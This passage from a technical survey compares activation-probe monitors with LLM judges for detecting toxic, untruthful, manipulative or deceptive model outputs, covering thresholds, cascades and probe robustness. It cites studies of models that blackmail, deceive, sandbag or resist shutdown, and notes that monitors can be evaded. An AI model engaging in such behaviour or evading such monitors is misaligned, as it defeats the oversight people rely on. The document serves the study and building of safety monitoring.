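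The first concerned a direction that separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. The direction's score did not cross its threshold in any of the 143 contexts that the team checked just before the model's turn, or in any of the 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe text that the researchers had started.

*Detecting Untruthful and Toxic Language Model Responses from Internal Concept Representations* gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of unsafe replies and tried to predict whether the model would continue them from its activations at the last token. The prompt's subject area could be predicted from the activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes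 trained on one subject and tested on another gave no improvement in five of six pairings.

The third result used directions for emotions in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. The scores made sense as descriptions of the scene. But activations can't reflect later tokens, so two versions of the scenario with the same opening had indistinguishable activations until their texts first differed. A high score during the opening therefore can't show which version will follow. Steering with the emotion directions also looked less specific when the team compared them with directions for unrelated topics such as cats and weather.

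A useful control is to compare only replies to the same request. Suppose a model answers two requests ten times each, and nine replies to the first are toxic but only one reply to the second is. A probe that uses the activation at the end of the request scores every reply to the first 0.9 and every reply to the second 0.1. Its AUROC over all 20 replies is 0.90, although it can't distinguish between replies to the same request. Its AUROC within each request is 0.5.

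To show that a probe detects something about the reply itself, the builder has to read activations after the model has started writing and get an AUROC above 0.5 among replies to the same request. A text-only baseline is still worth running, because an opening such as "Sure" may be enough to predict the rest of the reply. A test on subjects absent from the training data is also worthwhile.

Other work suggests that activations can sometimes give early warning of failure. *Goal-Drift Probes* studied an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B that often lost track of its objective during multi-step tasks. A linear probe predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. After the researchers removed information about the number of steps taken, AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer, and the probe also worked on types of task it had not trained on. But these were failures of competence rather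 than abuse, and an agent may already have lost track of its objective three steps before it fails.

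## Comparing the monitor with a judge that reads the text

A probe that works reasonably well may still be the wrong choice if a judge works better. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) claim that monitors built on concept representations are more accurate than models that judge outputs directly. Their first preprint bases this claim on benchmark scores that compare the monitors with judge models, mainly GPT-4o.

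### The judges' prompts

Beaglehole and colleagues asked GPT-4o one short question about each text. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick its most probable answer. They also told GPT-4o to reply with a single word or number, so it couldn't reason first. None of the prompts included a worked example.

GPT-4o judged whether an answer to a question was factual for HaluEval, and whether a statement was true or false for TruthGen. For ToxicChat, it judged whether a query contained toxic content, which according to the prompt "mainly includes offensiveness, sexism, and hateful speech". For AgentHarm, it judged whether a query would be harmful for a language model agent to execute. FAVA's prompt was the most detailed, with definitions of the dataset's six error types.

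The table compares GPT-4o's F1 with that of the best probe on any model the team tried. It also gives the best score from plain linear regression on the same model. In the ToxicChat and AgentHarm rows, the probes and GPT-4o classified requests, so these rows don't show how well either detects toxic replies.

| Benchmark | Monitored model | Best probe | Best linear regression | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
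| HaluEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.939 | 0.931 | 0.661 |
| FAVA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.652 | 0.620 | 0.660 |
| ToxicChat | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.544 |
| TruthGen | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.899 |
| AgentHarm | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.127 |

RFM produced the best probe on every benchmark except ToxicChat, but linear regression also beat GPT-4o on four of the five. Most of the probes' advantage therefore did not come from RFM's curved boundary.

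Two of the five comparisons are effectively ties. On TruthGen, the best probe leads GPT-4o by 0.010, and each score has an error of about 0.01. That probe was chosen by test score from 24 (eight methods on three models), while GPT-4o's score comes from one attempt with one prompt. On the 8B model, no probe reached GPT-4o's score. On FAVA, where the test sets are small and the errors are 0.04 to 0.05, GPT-4o leads by only 0.008.

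### Three large gaps

The preprint reports accuracy as well as F1, and together they determine how many bad texts a classifier caught. If E is the share of all texts it got wrong, then

correct flags, as a share of all texts = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

On AgentHarm, GPT-4o's accuracy was 53.13%, so E is 0.469 and it correctly flagged 3.4% of all tasks. Each malicious task has a harmless counterpart, so about half the test tasks should be harmful. GPT-4o therefore answered "no" to nearly every task, catching about 7% of the harmful ones and flagging fewer than 1% of the harmless ones.

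Llama 3.1 8B's scores on the same question imply that it flagged about 74% of the harmful tasks and 85% of the harmless ones, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o, by contrast, almost always answered "no". The most likely cause of both results is the question or the way the team processed the answers, so GPT-4o's F1 of 0.127 is poor evidence that it can't recognise a request for a forged passport.

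On HaluEval, GPT-4o had to rely on recall, because its prompt contained the question and the answer but not the background text that ChatGPT had used to write the false answers. Judging "Labour Party", for example, required recalling who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 and which party he belonged to. The probe could succeed without this information by detecting ChatGPT's style. Llama 3.1 8B probably contains fewer obscure facts than GPT-4o, so better recall is unlikely to explain the probe's lead of 0.278. Llama itself had an F1 of 0.525 when asked whether the answers were factual.

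GPT-4o's figures for the general HaluEval responses look like a mistake. They are identical to its figures for the question-answering examples: 65.2% accuracy, an F1 of 0.661, and the same two error estimates. They also conflict with LLM-Check's result on the general responses. LLM-Check correctly flagged almost none of those responses but was still 67.3% accurate, so at most about 33% of them can count as hallucinated. By the formula above, GPT-4o would have had to correctly flag about 34% of all responses, which is more than that maximum. Someone probably copied the row, and GPT-4o's real score on this set is unknown.

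The judge rows contain another error. They list Gemma 2 9B with an F1 of 0.887 and an accuracy of 51.9% on TruthGen, an arithmetically impossible combination.

ToxicChat gives the probes their most credible win. If 7.1% of the test messages were toxic, as in the whole dataset, the published scores imply roughly these rates:

| Classifier | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.544 | 42% | 1.0% |
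| Linear probe, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.754 | 69% | 1.1% |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large, fine-tuned | 0.772 | 75% | 1.5% |

At nearly the same false-positive rate, the probe caught far more toxic messages than GPT-4o, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the gap. But the definition of toxicity in GPT-4o's prompt may explain some of it, because ToxicChat's labels also cover some jailbreaks, which aren't necessarily offensive, sexist or hateful.

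The text classifier in the last row, fine-tuned on ToxicChat, has a higher F1 than every probe. But it raised slightly more false alarms than the linear probe, so the two may be about equally good. Either way, a model that reads only the text did as well as the probes once it was trained on the same kind of data.

### Labelled data against a prompt

The probes' main advantage was their training data. They were trained on labelled examples from the benchmarks themselves, 7,360 for FAVA and 3,500 for TruthGen, so they could learn each dataset's definition of a bad text and any quirks in its construction, while GPT-4o had only the prompt.

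GPT-4o did best on TruthGen and FAVA, where the prompt matched the labels, and it tied with the probes on both. On TruthGen, GPT-4o had to judge exactly what the labels record, and the FAVA prompt included the dataset's own definitions.

On HaluEval-Wild, GPT-4o sorted requests into six types using one-line descriptions, such as "queries that require complex reasoning". It agreed with the labels 46.2% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the best probe. GPT-4, a closely related model, had made most of those labels, with a check by hand, so GPT-4o's low score probably means that the short descriptions didn't convey how GPT-4 had applied the categories.

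The probes in these tests also saved no computation by reusing activations. The texts came from people and other models, so Llama or Gemma had to read each finished text before a probe could score it. In effect, the preprint compares a language model that has a trained classifier on top with another language model that received no training for the task. A fine-tuned judge would be the natural comparison, but the preprint includes one only on ToxicChat.

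Models newer than GPT-4o contain more knowledge and can reason before answering, so the scores are weak evidence of how probes compare with a current frontier model. The results support a narrower claim than the preprint makes, which is that a probe with labelled examples can beat an untuned prompt to GPT-4o, sometimes by a lot.

### Newer comparisons

A stronger test uses data unlike the probes' training examples. Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* for behaviours such as strategic deception, self-preservation and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They broke these behaviours down into 18 "misalignment indicators", finer-grained processes that may occur while a model is misbehaving. They then used an automated pipeline to generate multi-turn conversations for training linear probes to detect the indicators.

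The test material came from other sources and combined established benchmarks, conversations in which an automated system tried to elicit bad behaviour, and ordinary harmless conversations. Across five misaligned behaviours, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 on the unseen benchmarks and matched a strong language model judge, with few false alarms on the harmless conversations.

This is better evidence for probes than the scores against GPT-4o, because the probes couldn't gain an advantage by learning the quirks of the test benchmarks. But the claim is weaker, since the probes only matched the judge. The result may not carry over to factual errors or abuse, because the behaviours tested are closer to lying.

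Probes have a clearer lead when the judge can't yet see the response. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tried to predict from this reasoning whether the final response would be unsafe. A linear probe on the activations did better than GPT-4.1, other text classifiers and human readers, and needed only about 100 training examples.

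In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, the probe could predict, after 20 sentences of reasoning, the safety of a response that came up to 50 sentences later. The findings held for Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and on several benchmarks of harmful requests.

A judge that reads the final response has a much easier task, so this result supports using probes for early warning rather than for checking finished text. The probe may also be detecting requests that tend to produce unsafe responses, the kind of shortcut that Fomin and colleagues warn about.

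Other recent comparisons look more like ties. *Value Probes* (2026), a study of automated auditing, found that probes and a high-capacity judge were nearly equal at choosing which conversations to pursue, at three model sizes. Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe was practically tied with GPT-4o-mini on harmful requests. AISI's judge did better than its probes on lies told by models trained to lie, although the judge could read the reasoning that had been used to select the lies.

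### Giving a judge an honest alternative

Activations can also help a judge directly. A judge that sees only one response cannot know how honest that response could have been. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) steer the monitored model to write a more honest answer to the same question and show the judge both answers.

They applied the method to manipulation, which they define as trying to influence someone's beliefs, desires or emotions for reasons other than telling the truth. A manipulative response can be factually accurate, so monitoring for manipulation covers some deception that a monitor for lies would miss. One of their categories is "manufactured scarcity", where the model invents urgency to push the user into a decision.

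Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 40 questions for each of 13 categories. Gemma 2 2B answered each question twice, once normally and once with an instruction to manipulate. To find the steering vector v, the team took a single question and searched for the vector that makes the normal answer y most likely even when the prompt x contains the manipulative instruction. This means minimising

−Σₖ log P(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, v)

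where yₖ is the answer's k-th token. The search took about 30 steps. The team then added the vector at layer 10 to produce an alternative to every answer, and asked the judge to rate both answers from 0 to 10. Only the rating of the original answer counted. If that answer was manipulative, the contrast should make this easier to see. If it was already honest, the alternative should be similar and the rating should stay low.

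Averaged over nine categories, the alternative raised GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.893 to 0.946 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 0.859 to 0.929. The figures below are calculated from all the answers for each task pooled together, which gives lower values for manipulation. The second task was flattery in feedback on poems.

| Judge | Task | Answer alone | With steered alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Manipulation | 0.813 | 0.730 |
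| GPT-4.1 | Manipulation | 0.846 | 0.911 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Flattery | 0.709 | 0.848 |
| GPT-4.1 | Flattery | 0.957 | 0.907 |

The alternative answer made the judge less accurate in two of the four cases. GPT-4.1 already detected the flattery, which was fairly obvious, so the alternative could do little to help. On the harder task, the alternative seems to have confused GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model. Its AUROC fell from 0.980 to 0.785 on the pairs it had ranked correctly without the alternative.

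Most of the benefit came from pairs that the judge, GPT-4.1, had initially misranked. On these 65 of the 360 manipulation pairs, the alternative raised the judge's AUROC from 0.485 to 0.815. On the other 295, the AUROC rose only from 0.930 to 0.945. Eshuijs and colleagues note that part of the first increase is regression to the mean, because they selected those pairs for the judge's mistakes.

A builder without access to the activations can get some of the same benefit by prompting the model for a more honest alternative. When "Please be objective and honest in your response" was added to the prompt that produced the alternative, GPT-4.1's pooled AUROC was 0.876. Prompting therefore gave nearly half the improvement from steering, which reached 0.911. Simply sampling another answer lowered the AUROC to 0.778. So the alternative has to be more honest, and steering achieves this better than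 prompting.

The method also raised AUROC from 0.832 to 0.892 when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers. Eight of the nine vectors trained on other categories also beat the judge on its own.

It is less certain how much of this reflects honesty. Steering made the model mention more often that it is an AI, and the judge may have been responding partly to these disclaimers. The labels record which instruction the model received. Human annotators often disagreed about individual answers, but they rated the answers written under the manipulative instruction as more manipulative in 92% of the retained questions. The team also dropped four of the 13 categories because GPT-4.1 couldn't reliably tell the two answers apart when it saw them side by side. Human ratings were also weak for those categories, but dropping them favours a method that relies on side-by-side comparison.

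Each check requires the monitored model to write a second answer and the judge to read both, so this method takes more compute than a judge alone. It suits audits of a limited number of responses better than monitoring every reply of a busy chatbot. Unreliable steering is less of a problem here than it would be if it changed the chatbot's answers, since users never see the steered text.

### A fair test

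A fair comparison of the monitor and the judge starts with the same examples and labels. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) has a good design for agents, comparing a monitor that uses only visible text, one that uses activations, and one that combines the two, all with access to the same history. For one set of agent tasks, the text monitor combines word and character frequencies, information about the available tools, and a 14-billion-parameter model's answers to three questions about what will happen next, which makes it much harder to beat than a single short prompt.

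The combined monitor tests whether activations add information beyond the text, which comparing the probe with the judge doesn't settle. It can be a small classifier trained on the two scores. Like the aggregator for several layers, it needs scores for examples that the underlying monitors didn't train on. If the combination does no better than the judge alone, the probe's only remaining advantages are speed and cost.

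The judge also needs to know what the labels mean. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) uses judges to assess repairs that agents plan for computer networks. The judge's instructions define "repair distance" exactly, because one question is about it, and include the limit of ten actions per agent, because other questions depend on it. For toxicity, the equivalent would be to give the judge the annotators' full guidelines and a few borderline examples.

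The test labels shouldn't come from the judge being tested or a closely related model, because mistakes that appear in both the labels and the judge's answers would count as correct. Human labels on the test set avoid this problem, even if a language model labelled the training data.

The test should include a trained judge as well as a prompted one. Fine-tuning the model that the probe reads, on the same training examples, gives the cleanest comparison because both methods then start with the same knowledge. If the fine-tuned judge matches the probe, the labelled examples probably explain the probe's lead over a prompted judge. The test should also include a current frontier model with a carefully tuned prompt, since many builders would use one. The builder should tune that prompt on the same validation data used to choose the probe's layer, and settle every choice before looking at the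 test set.

Probes can also benefit from instructions. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a judge-style instruction after the user's message and reads the activation there, which improves results on unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing's version processed the whole conversation a second time, but this one reuses the intermediate results the model has already stored, processes only the added instruction, and then discards it. A builder who spends a week improving the judge's prompt should also try instructions for the probe.

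Both monitors should then have the same false-positive rate. This requires a graded score from the judge, because a plain "yes" or "no" allows only one operating point. The network study gets one by setting the temperature to 0 and recording the log-probabilities of the judge's first answer token. With these, a suitable score is

score = log P("yes") − log P("no")

The study turns off the judge's reasoning so that its first token is a valid answer. If a judge reasons first, or is a commercial model that doesn't provide its probabilities, a builder can ask it for a rating from 0 to 10 instead, although this allows only a few thresholds.

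To compare the monitors at a 1% false-positive rate, the builder runs both on 1,000 acceptable responses from outside the test set and sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags ten of them. Their recall on the test set can then be compared, as long as both still flag about 1% of the acceptable responses there. On AgentHarm, this comparison would have shown whether GPT-4o ranked harmful tasks above harmless ones even though it answered "no" to almost all of them.

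The test set should be large enough to distinguish a real difference between the probe and the judge from chance. Suppose the probe catches 150 of 200 bad responses and the judge catches 140. The strength of this evidence depends on how often they disagree. If the probe alone caught 25 responses and the judge alone caught 15, the standard error of the difference is about √(25 + 15), or 6.3, so the probe's lead of 10 could easily be luck. If those counts were 11 and 1, the standard error would be about 3.5, and the same lead would be fairly convincing.

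The test should include at least one source that is new to every trained monitor. For example, a builder could train on trivia answers and test on long medical answers, or train on abuse from one website and test on chatbot replies. Reporting results separately for each source shows whether a monitor does well on familiar data but poorly elsewhere. A test of response monitors should also include good and bad replies to the same request, so that neither monitor can succeed by classifying the request alone.

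The monitor and the judge also differ in how much computation they need per response. Probes save computation by reusing the model's activations, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes. A linear probe applied to every token of a 500-token reply from Llama 3.1 8B needs about 2 million multiplications, while a judge with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion to read the same reply.

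A company may want separate probes for many kinds of bad response, but running even a large number can take little compute. *GateWatch* (2026) stress-tests a system that runs 1,000 small probes alongside a language model. It also notes that the weights of many ordinary probes become a burden.

These savings disappear if the text came from a closed model, because an open model then has to read it again to provide activations. The builder should count that extra reading, any added instruction, and the delay before a flag appears. One-off work also counts, since a probe is fitted to one model's activations and a new version usually requires collecting activations and training again, whereas the same judge can read the new model's text.

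## Setting the threshold and running the monitor

Most chatbots rarely give toxic responses, so a monitor with a low false-positive rate can still flag more harmless responses than toxic ones. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 responses, of which 1,000 are toxic. The table shows the results at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Toxic, flagged | Acceptable, flagged | Precision |
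|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| Higher | 75% | 0.1% | 750 | 99 | 88% |

Raising the threshold avoids 891 false alarms but misses another 150 toxic responses. That is worthwhile if a miss is less than about six times as bad as a false alarm.

A builder can make this trade-off explicit by giving each kind of error a weight. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on validation data:

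(50 × false-positive rate + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

In the example above, the lower threshold does better under the formula, with an average of 1.8% against 2.4% at the higher one, even though the weights seem to favour a strict threshold. The weights apply to error rates, not to numbers of errors. With 99 acceptable responses for every toxic one, a single false alarm counts only about a tenth as much as a single miss. If toxic responses were 100 times rarer, it would count about a thousandth as much. Before adopting weights like these, a builder should work out what they imply for individual errors at the real base rate.

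### Choosing the threshold on ordinary traffic

A benchmark with a few hundred acceptable texts is too small to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A better method is to score a large sample of ordinary traffic and set the threshold so that only 0.1% of the sample scores above it. With 10,000 responses, only ten would score above the threshold, so the true rate could easily be 0.07% or 0.13%. With 100,000, the typical error falls to about 0.01 percentage points.

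This method assumes that almost all of the traffic is acceptable. If 1% of it is toxic, a threshold that flags 0.1% of all responses can catch at most 10% of the toxic ones. When bad responses are this common, people have to read the highest-scoring responses in the sample and remove the bad ones before setting the threshold.

The rate can also change when the traffic does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of systems that stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team set the thresholds of two early versions, both using text classifiers, to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

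The team ran its final system in shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, scoring live traffic without acting on it. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Shadow deployment lets developers measure how many users a threshold would affect before any of them loses a response. It also provides a much larger sample than the 5,000 Claude.ai conversations used in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) to test an earlier text-based system. That system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

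After launch, someone should regularly label a random sample of flagged responses to check precision. Checking recall is much harder, because the missed responses are scattered among the unflagged ones. At the higher threshold in the example, 250 toxic responses remain among 99,151 unflagged responses, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only two or three. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds more of them, but the builder must correct for the uneven sampling when estimating recall. Deliberate evasion, or training a model on the monitor's score, can weaken the monitor.

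The labels from these checks can also improve the probe. In a summary of their work on high-stakes conversations, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target data to the synthetic training set raised mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. Adding 256 examples raised it above 0.97, better than any of the language models they had tried as judges. But half of these examples were high-stakes, and to find 128 toxic responses at a base rate of 1%, a team would have to read about 12,800 random responses. Using flagged responses is quicker, but they over-represent the kinds of abuse the monitor already catches.

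### Turning token scores into a response score

Many probes score every token, so judging a whole response requires combining the scores into one number. The simplest choices are the mean, which dilutes a short insult in a long reply, and the maximum, which produces more false alarms as texts get longer because each extra token is another chance for a high score.

If each harmless token has a probability q of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, the probability of a false alarm in a text of n tokens is

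1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1 in 100,000, this is 0.5% for a 500-token reply and 9.5% for a 10,000-token one. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real rate rises more slowly with length, but a threshold set on short replies will still be too low for long ones.

Another option is to learn how much weight each token should get:

score = Σ wₜsₜ, where wₜ = exp(uₜ) / Σ exp(uⱼ)

Here sₜ is the score of token t and uₜ measures the token's importance. An attention probe learns a separate direction in activation space to calculate uₜ, while a softmax probe calculates it from sₜ.

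Suppose a 200-token reply contains a five-token insult. Each token of the insult scores 4 and every other token scores −2. The mean is −1.85, but with u equal to the score, the weighted average is 3.47, so a threshold of 0 catches the insult. If the same insult appears in a 20,000-token text, the weighted average falls to −1.45, because the harmless tokens each have a tiny weight but together outweigh the insult.

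Google DeepMind's team found the same problem on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, after training these probes and setting their thresholds on much shorter prompts. Each long prompt contained a large amount of code and either an ordinary coding request or a request for help with an attack.

| How the probe combines tokens | Attack requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
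| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights across the whole text | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximums | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest learned average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The probe that added up 20 maximums flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 1.1% of the short ones. The windowed probe in the last row did well because tokens elsewhere in the text can't dilute the evidence inside a window. A probe with learned weights worked about as well when trained on long prompts. It missed 1.3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts, but training it this way took 22 times the resources.

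McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite ranking on high-stakes conversations. The mean, the softmax probe and the attention probe did best, ahead of both the maximum and the highest average in any 40-token window. Using only the last token consistently did badly. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. A short window is therefore a sensible starting point for detecting insults and wrong dates, and an average over the whole text for properties such as a condescending tone. When text lengths vary widely, the builder can also set a separate threshold for each length range, using ordinary traffic in that range.

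A monitor that runs while the model is writing can use a running average, which needs only one stored number:

averageₜ = 0.5 × scoreₜ + 0.5 × averageₜ₋₁

If the token scores jump from 0 to 1 and stay there, the average rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor raises a flag at the third high-scoring token in a row, and an isolated high score doesn't trigger it.

Training such a monitor is awkward when the labels apply to whole conversations, because two conversations can begin with the same harmless words before one turns harmful. An ordinary logistic loss at every token would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Anthropic's team avoided this by giving each position a weight that grows exponentially with its current score, averaged over 16 tokens. Positions that the probe scores as harmless then hardly affect the loss, even in a conversation labelled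 harmful, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large penalty.

### What follows a flag

The best threshold depends on what happens to flagged responses. If the system only logs them for review, a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time. At two minutes per response, the 1,890 responses flagged at the lower threshold in the example would take 63 hours to review, and the 849 flagged at the higher one would take 28. Logging doesn't protect the user who received the response, but it provides labels for later checks.

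Withholding a response protects the user, but each false alarm deprives someone of a useful answer, so the threshold should be high. If the chatbot displays text as it writes, the monitor can only stop the rest of the response, unless the system delays the display by a few words.

Regenerating the response is less disruptive. The system discards the flagged text and has the model try again, so a false alarm uses some extra computation and makes the user wait briefly. The monitor has to check the new response too, and the builder needs to decide what happens after several failed attempts. Regeneration works best when the failure was partly chance, as with an unprovoked insult. A model that has no information about an obscure person will probably invent a different birthplace the second time, so running a search is a better response to a factual error.

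Finally, the system can send flagged responses to a judge, in what is called a cascade. Suppose the judge receives the 1,890 responses flagged at the lower threshold, confirms 90% of the toxic ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. That leaves 810 correct flags and about 50 false alarms, for a recall of 81% and a precision of 94%. Both figures are better than at the higher threshold without a judge, and the judge processes fewer than 2% of the responses. The judge can't recover any of the 100 toxic responses that the probe missed, so the probe's threshold should be low. In practice the judge may do worse than this on the flagged responses, since some texts that the probe misclassifies will also be hard for the judge to classify.

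### Cascades in use

The published cascades mostly target misuse or risk rather than factual errors, lies or abusive replies. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested ways to detect requests for information about biological weapons. They gave the average cost of a cascade as

cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

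where f is the share of harmless texts that the first stage passes on. Harmful texts are so rare in their setting that they hardly affect the total.

The study, which covered only prompts, tested a linear probe as a first stage, using the highest value of a running average. On its own, the probe performed about as well as separate classifiers that used 2% to 9% as much compute as the main model. Placed in front of a classifier based on the largest model, it cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. The exact savings are uncertain because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret and the study used illustrative compute figures.

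Anthropic's 2026 system also monitors the response as Claude writes it. A linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In the month-long shadow deployment, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged about one in 110 of those exchanges. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't report how many of those flags were correct.

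The compute formula explains most of the savings. An earlier cascade used a small text classifier as its first stage, which needed about a third as much compute as the second stage and sent on about 10% of the traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. A probe needs almost no compute, so sending on 5.5% of the traffic brings the figure down to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's. This matches the eightfold saving the team reports. The total saving over running a single classifier on all traffic was about fortyfold, but part of that came from a newer second-stage model and other engineering improvements.

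Combining the probe with a classifier also improved accuracy. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from attempts to get around the safeguards, the pair missed fewer harmful responses than two text classifiers combined. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests the probe makes partly different mistakes.

Google DeepMind's cascade for Gemini, from January 2026, uses two thresholds on the probe score. It accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. The study covers only inputs, so it doesn't show how well the probes would monitor Gemini's responses. The table gives the error on the test data, weighted most heavily toward false alarms on ordinary prompts.

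| Classifier | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% |

The selected probe costs over 10,000 times less than a language model. In these results it beats only the weakest of the three language models, although the paper claims in places that its probes outperform language models. The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of short attack requests. The probe flagged more ordinary coding requests than Gemini 2.5 Flash did (0.7% against 0.3%) but fewer harmless cybersecurity questions (6.7% against 14.1%).

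When the system deferred 8% of cases to Flash, its weighted error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the improvement may not be real. The saving from using Flash on so few cases is much more certain. The findings have informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

McKenzie's team instead scored every conversation with the probe, sent those closest to the median score to a language model, and averaged the two scores. This beat either method alone at a range of computing budgets, even when the language model was less accurate than the probe. The rule suits their test data, where half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the uncertain cases lay near the median. In traffic where 1% of responses are bad, the median response is clearly harmless, and the uncertain cases are nearer the 99th percentile.

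Their results also show why a probe may need a second stage. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model 55%. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, precision would be about 30% for the probe and 36% for the language model. The probe made some obvious mistakes, such as flagging "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit".

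The first stage lets most responses skip the judge only if bad responses are rare. Mishra, Asai and colleagues found a 59.8% hallucination rate for ChatGPT. At that rate, even a perfect first stage would let only about 40% of responses skip the judge. For factual errors, it makes more sense to send individual claims to the judge, or to flag only the most harmful errors.

### When the model changes

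All of these systems need the monitored model's activations, so whoever runs the model also has to run the probe and recheck it after every model update.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how much routine model updates damage activation monitors. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models and retested the unchanged probes. The 2,520 test cases covered different combinations of model, probe, layer, training sample and update.

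Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to reduce the resources needed to run it, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, perhaps partly because two of the seven fine-tuned versions had been trained to remove such information from text.

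A small fall in AUROC can hide a larger fall in recall at a low false-positive rate. For harmful requests, median AUROC fell by 0.024 across all updates, but median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. Response monitors may degrade more than this. In a comparison of only 12 cases, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that used the response and by 0.030 for probes that used the prompt.

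Retraining usually solves the problem. In 42 cases that Duan checked, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updated models still represented the information but in a different direction. He also tested a repair that needs no new labels. The builder runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation a′ onto the old one. The old probe can then score new responses:

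score = w · (Aa′) + b

This was enough in all 111 cases that needed repair, although a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or reached 0.70. For personal information, the repaired probes had an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.86, almost exactly the original value. The repair requires a copy of the old model, and Duan tested it on only two fairly small models. Even after a successful repair, the builder should reset the threshold using the new model's traffic, because AUROC doesn't show whether all the scores have moved up or down.

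### Moving a monitor to another model

A probe can't normally move to an unrelated model, because the numbers in the two models' activations have different meanings. In October 2026, Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, described a way around this. They choose several hundred example texts, called anchors, and run them through both models. They then describe each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors:

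r(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(aₖ))]

Here x is the new text, a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, and g joins a text's activations from all layers into one vector. Two models may represent an insult with different numbers, but in both models it may lie close to the anchors that are insults and far from those that are recipes. A probe trained on the angles in one model can then classify texts in the other without labels from the second model.

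The table compares these probes' AUROC on the model that supplied their training data with their AUROC on another model. For each target model, Bakker and Louizos chose the source probe that worked best on the remaining models.

| Test data | Same model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.891 | 0.731 |

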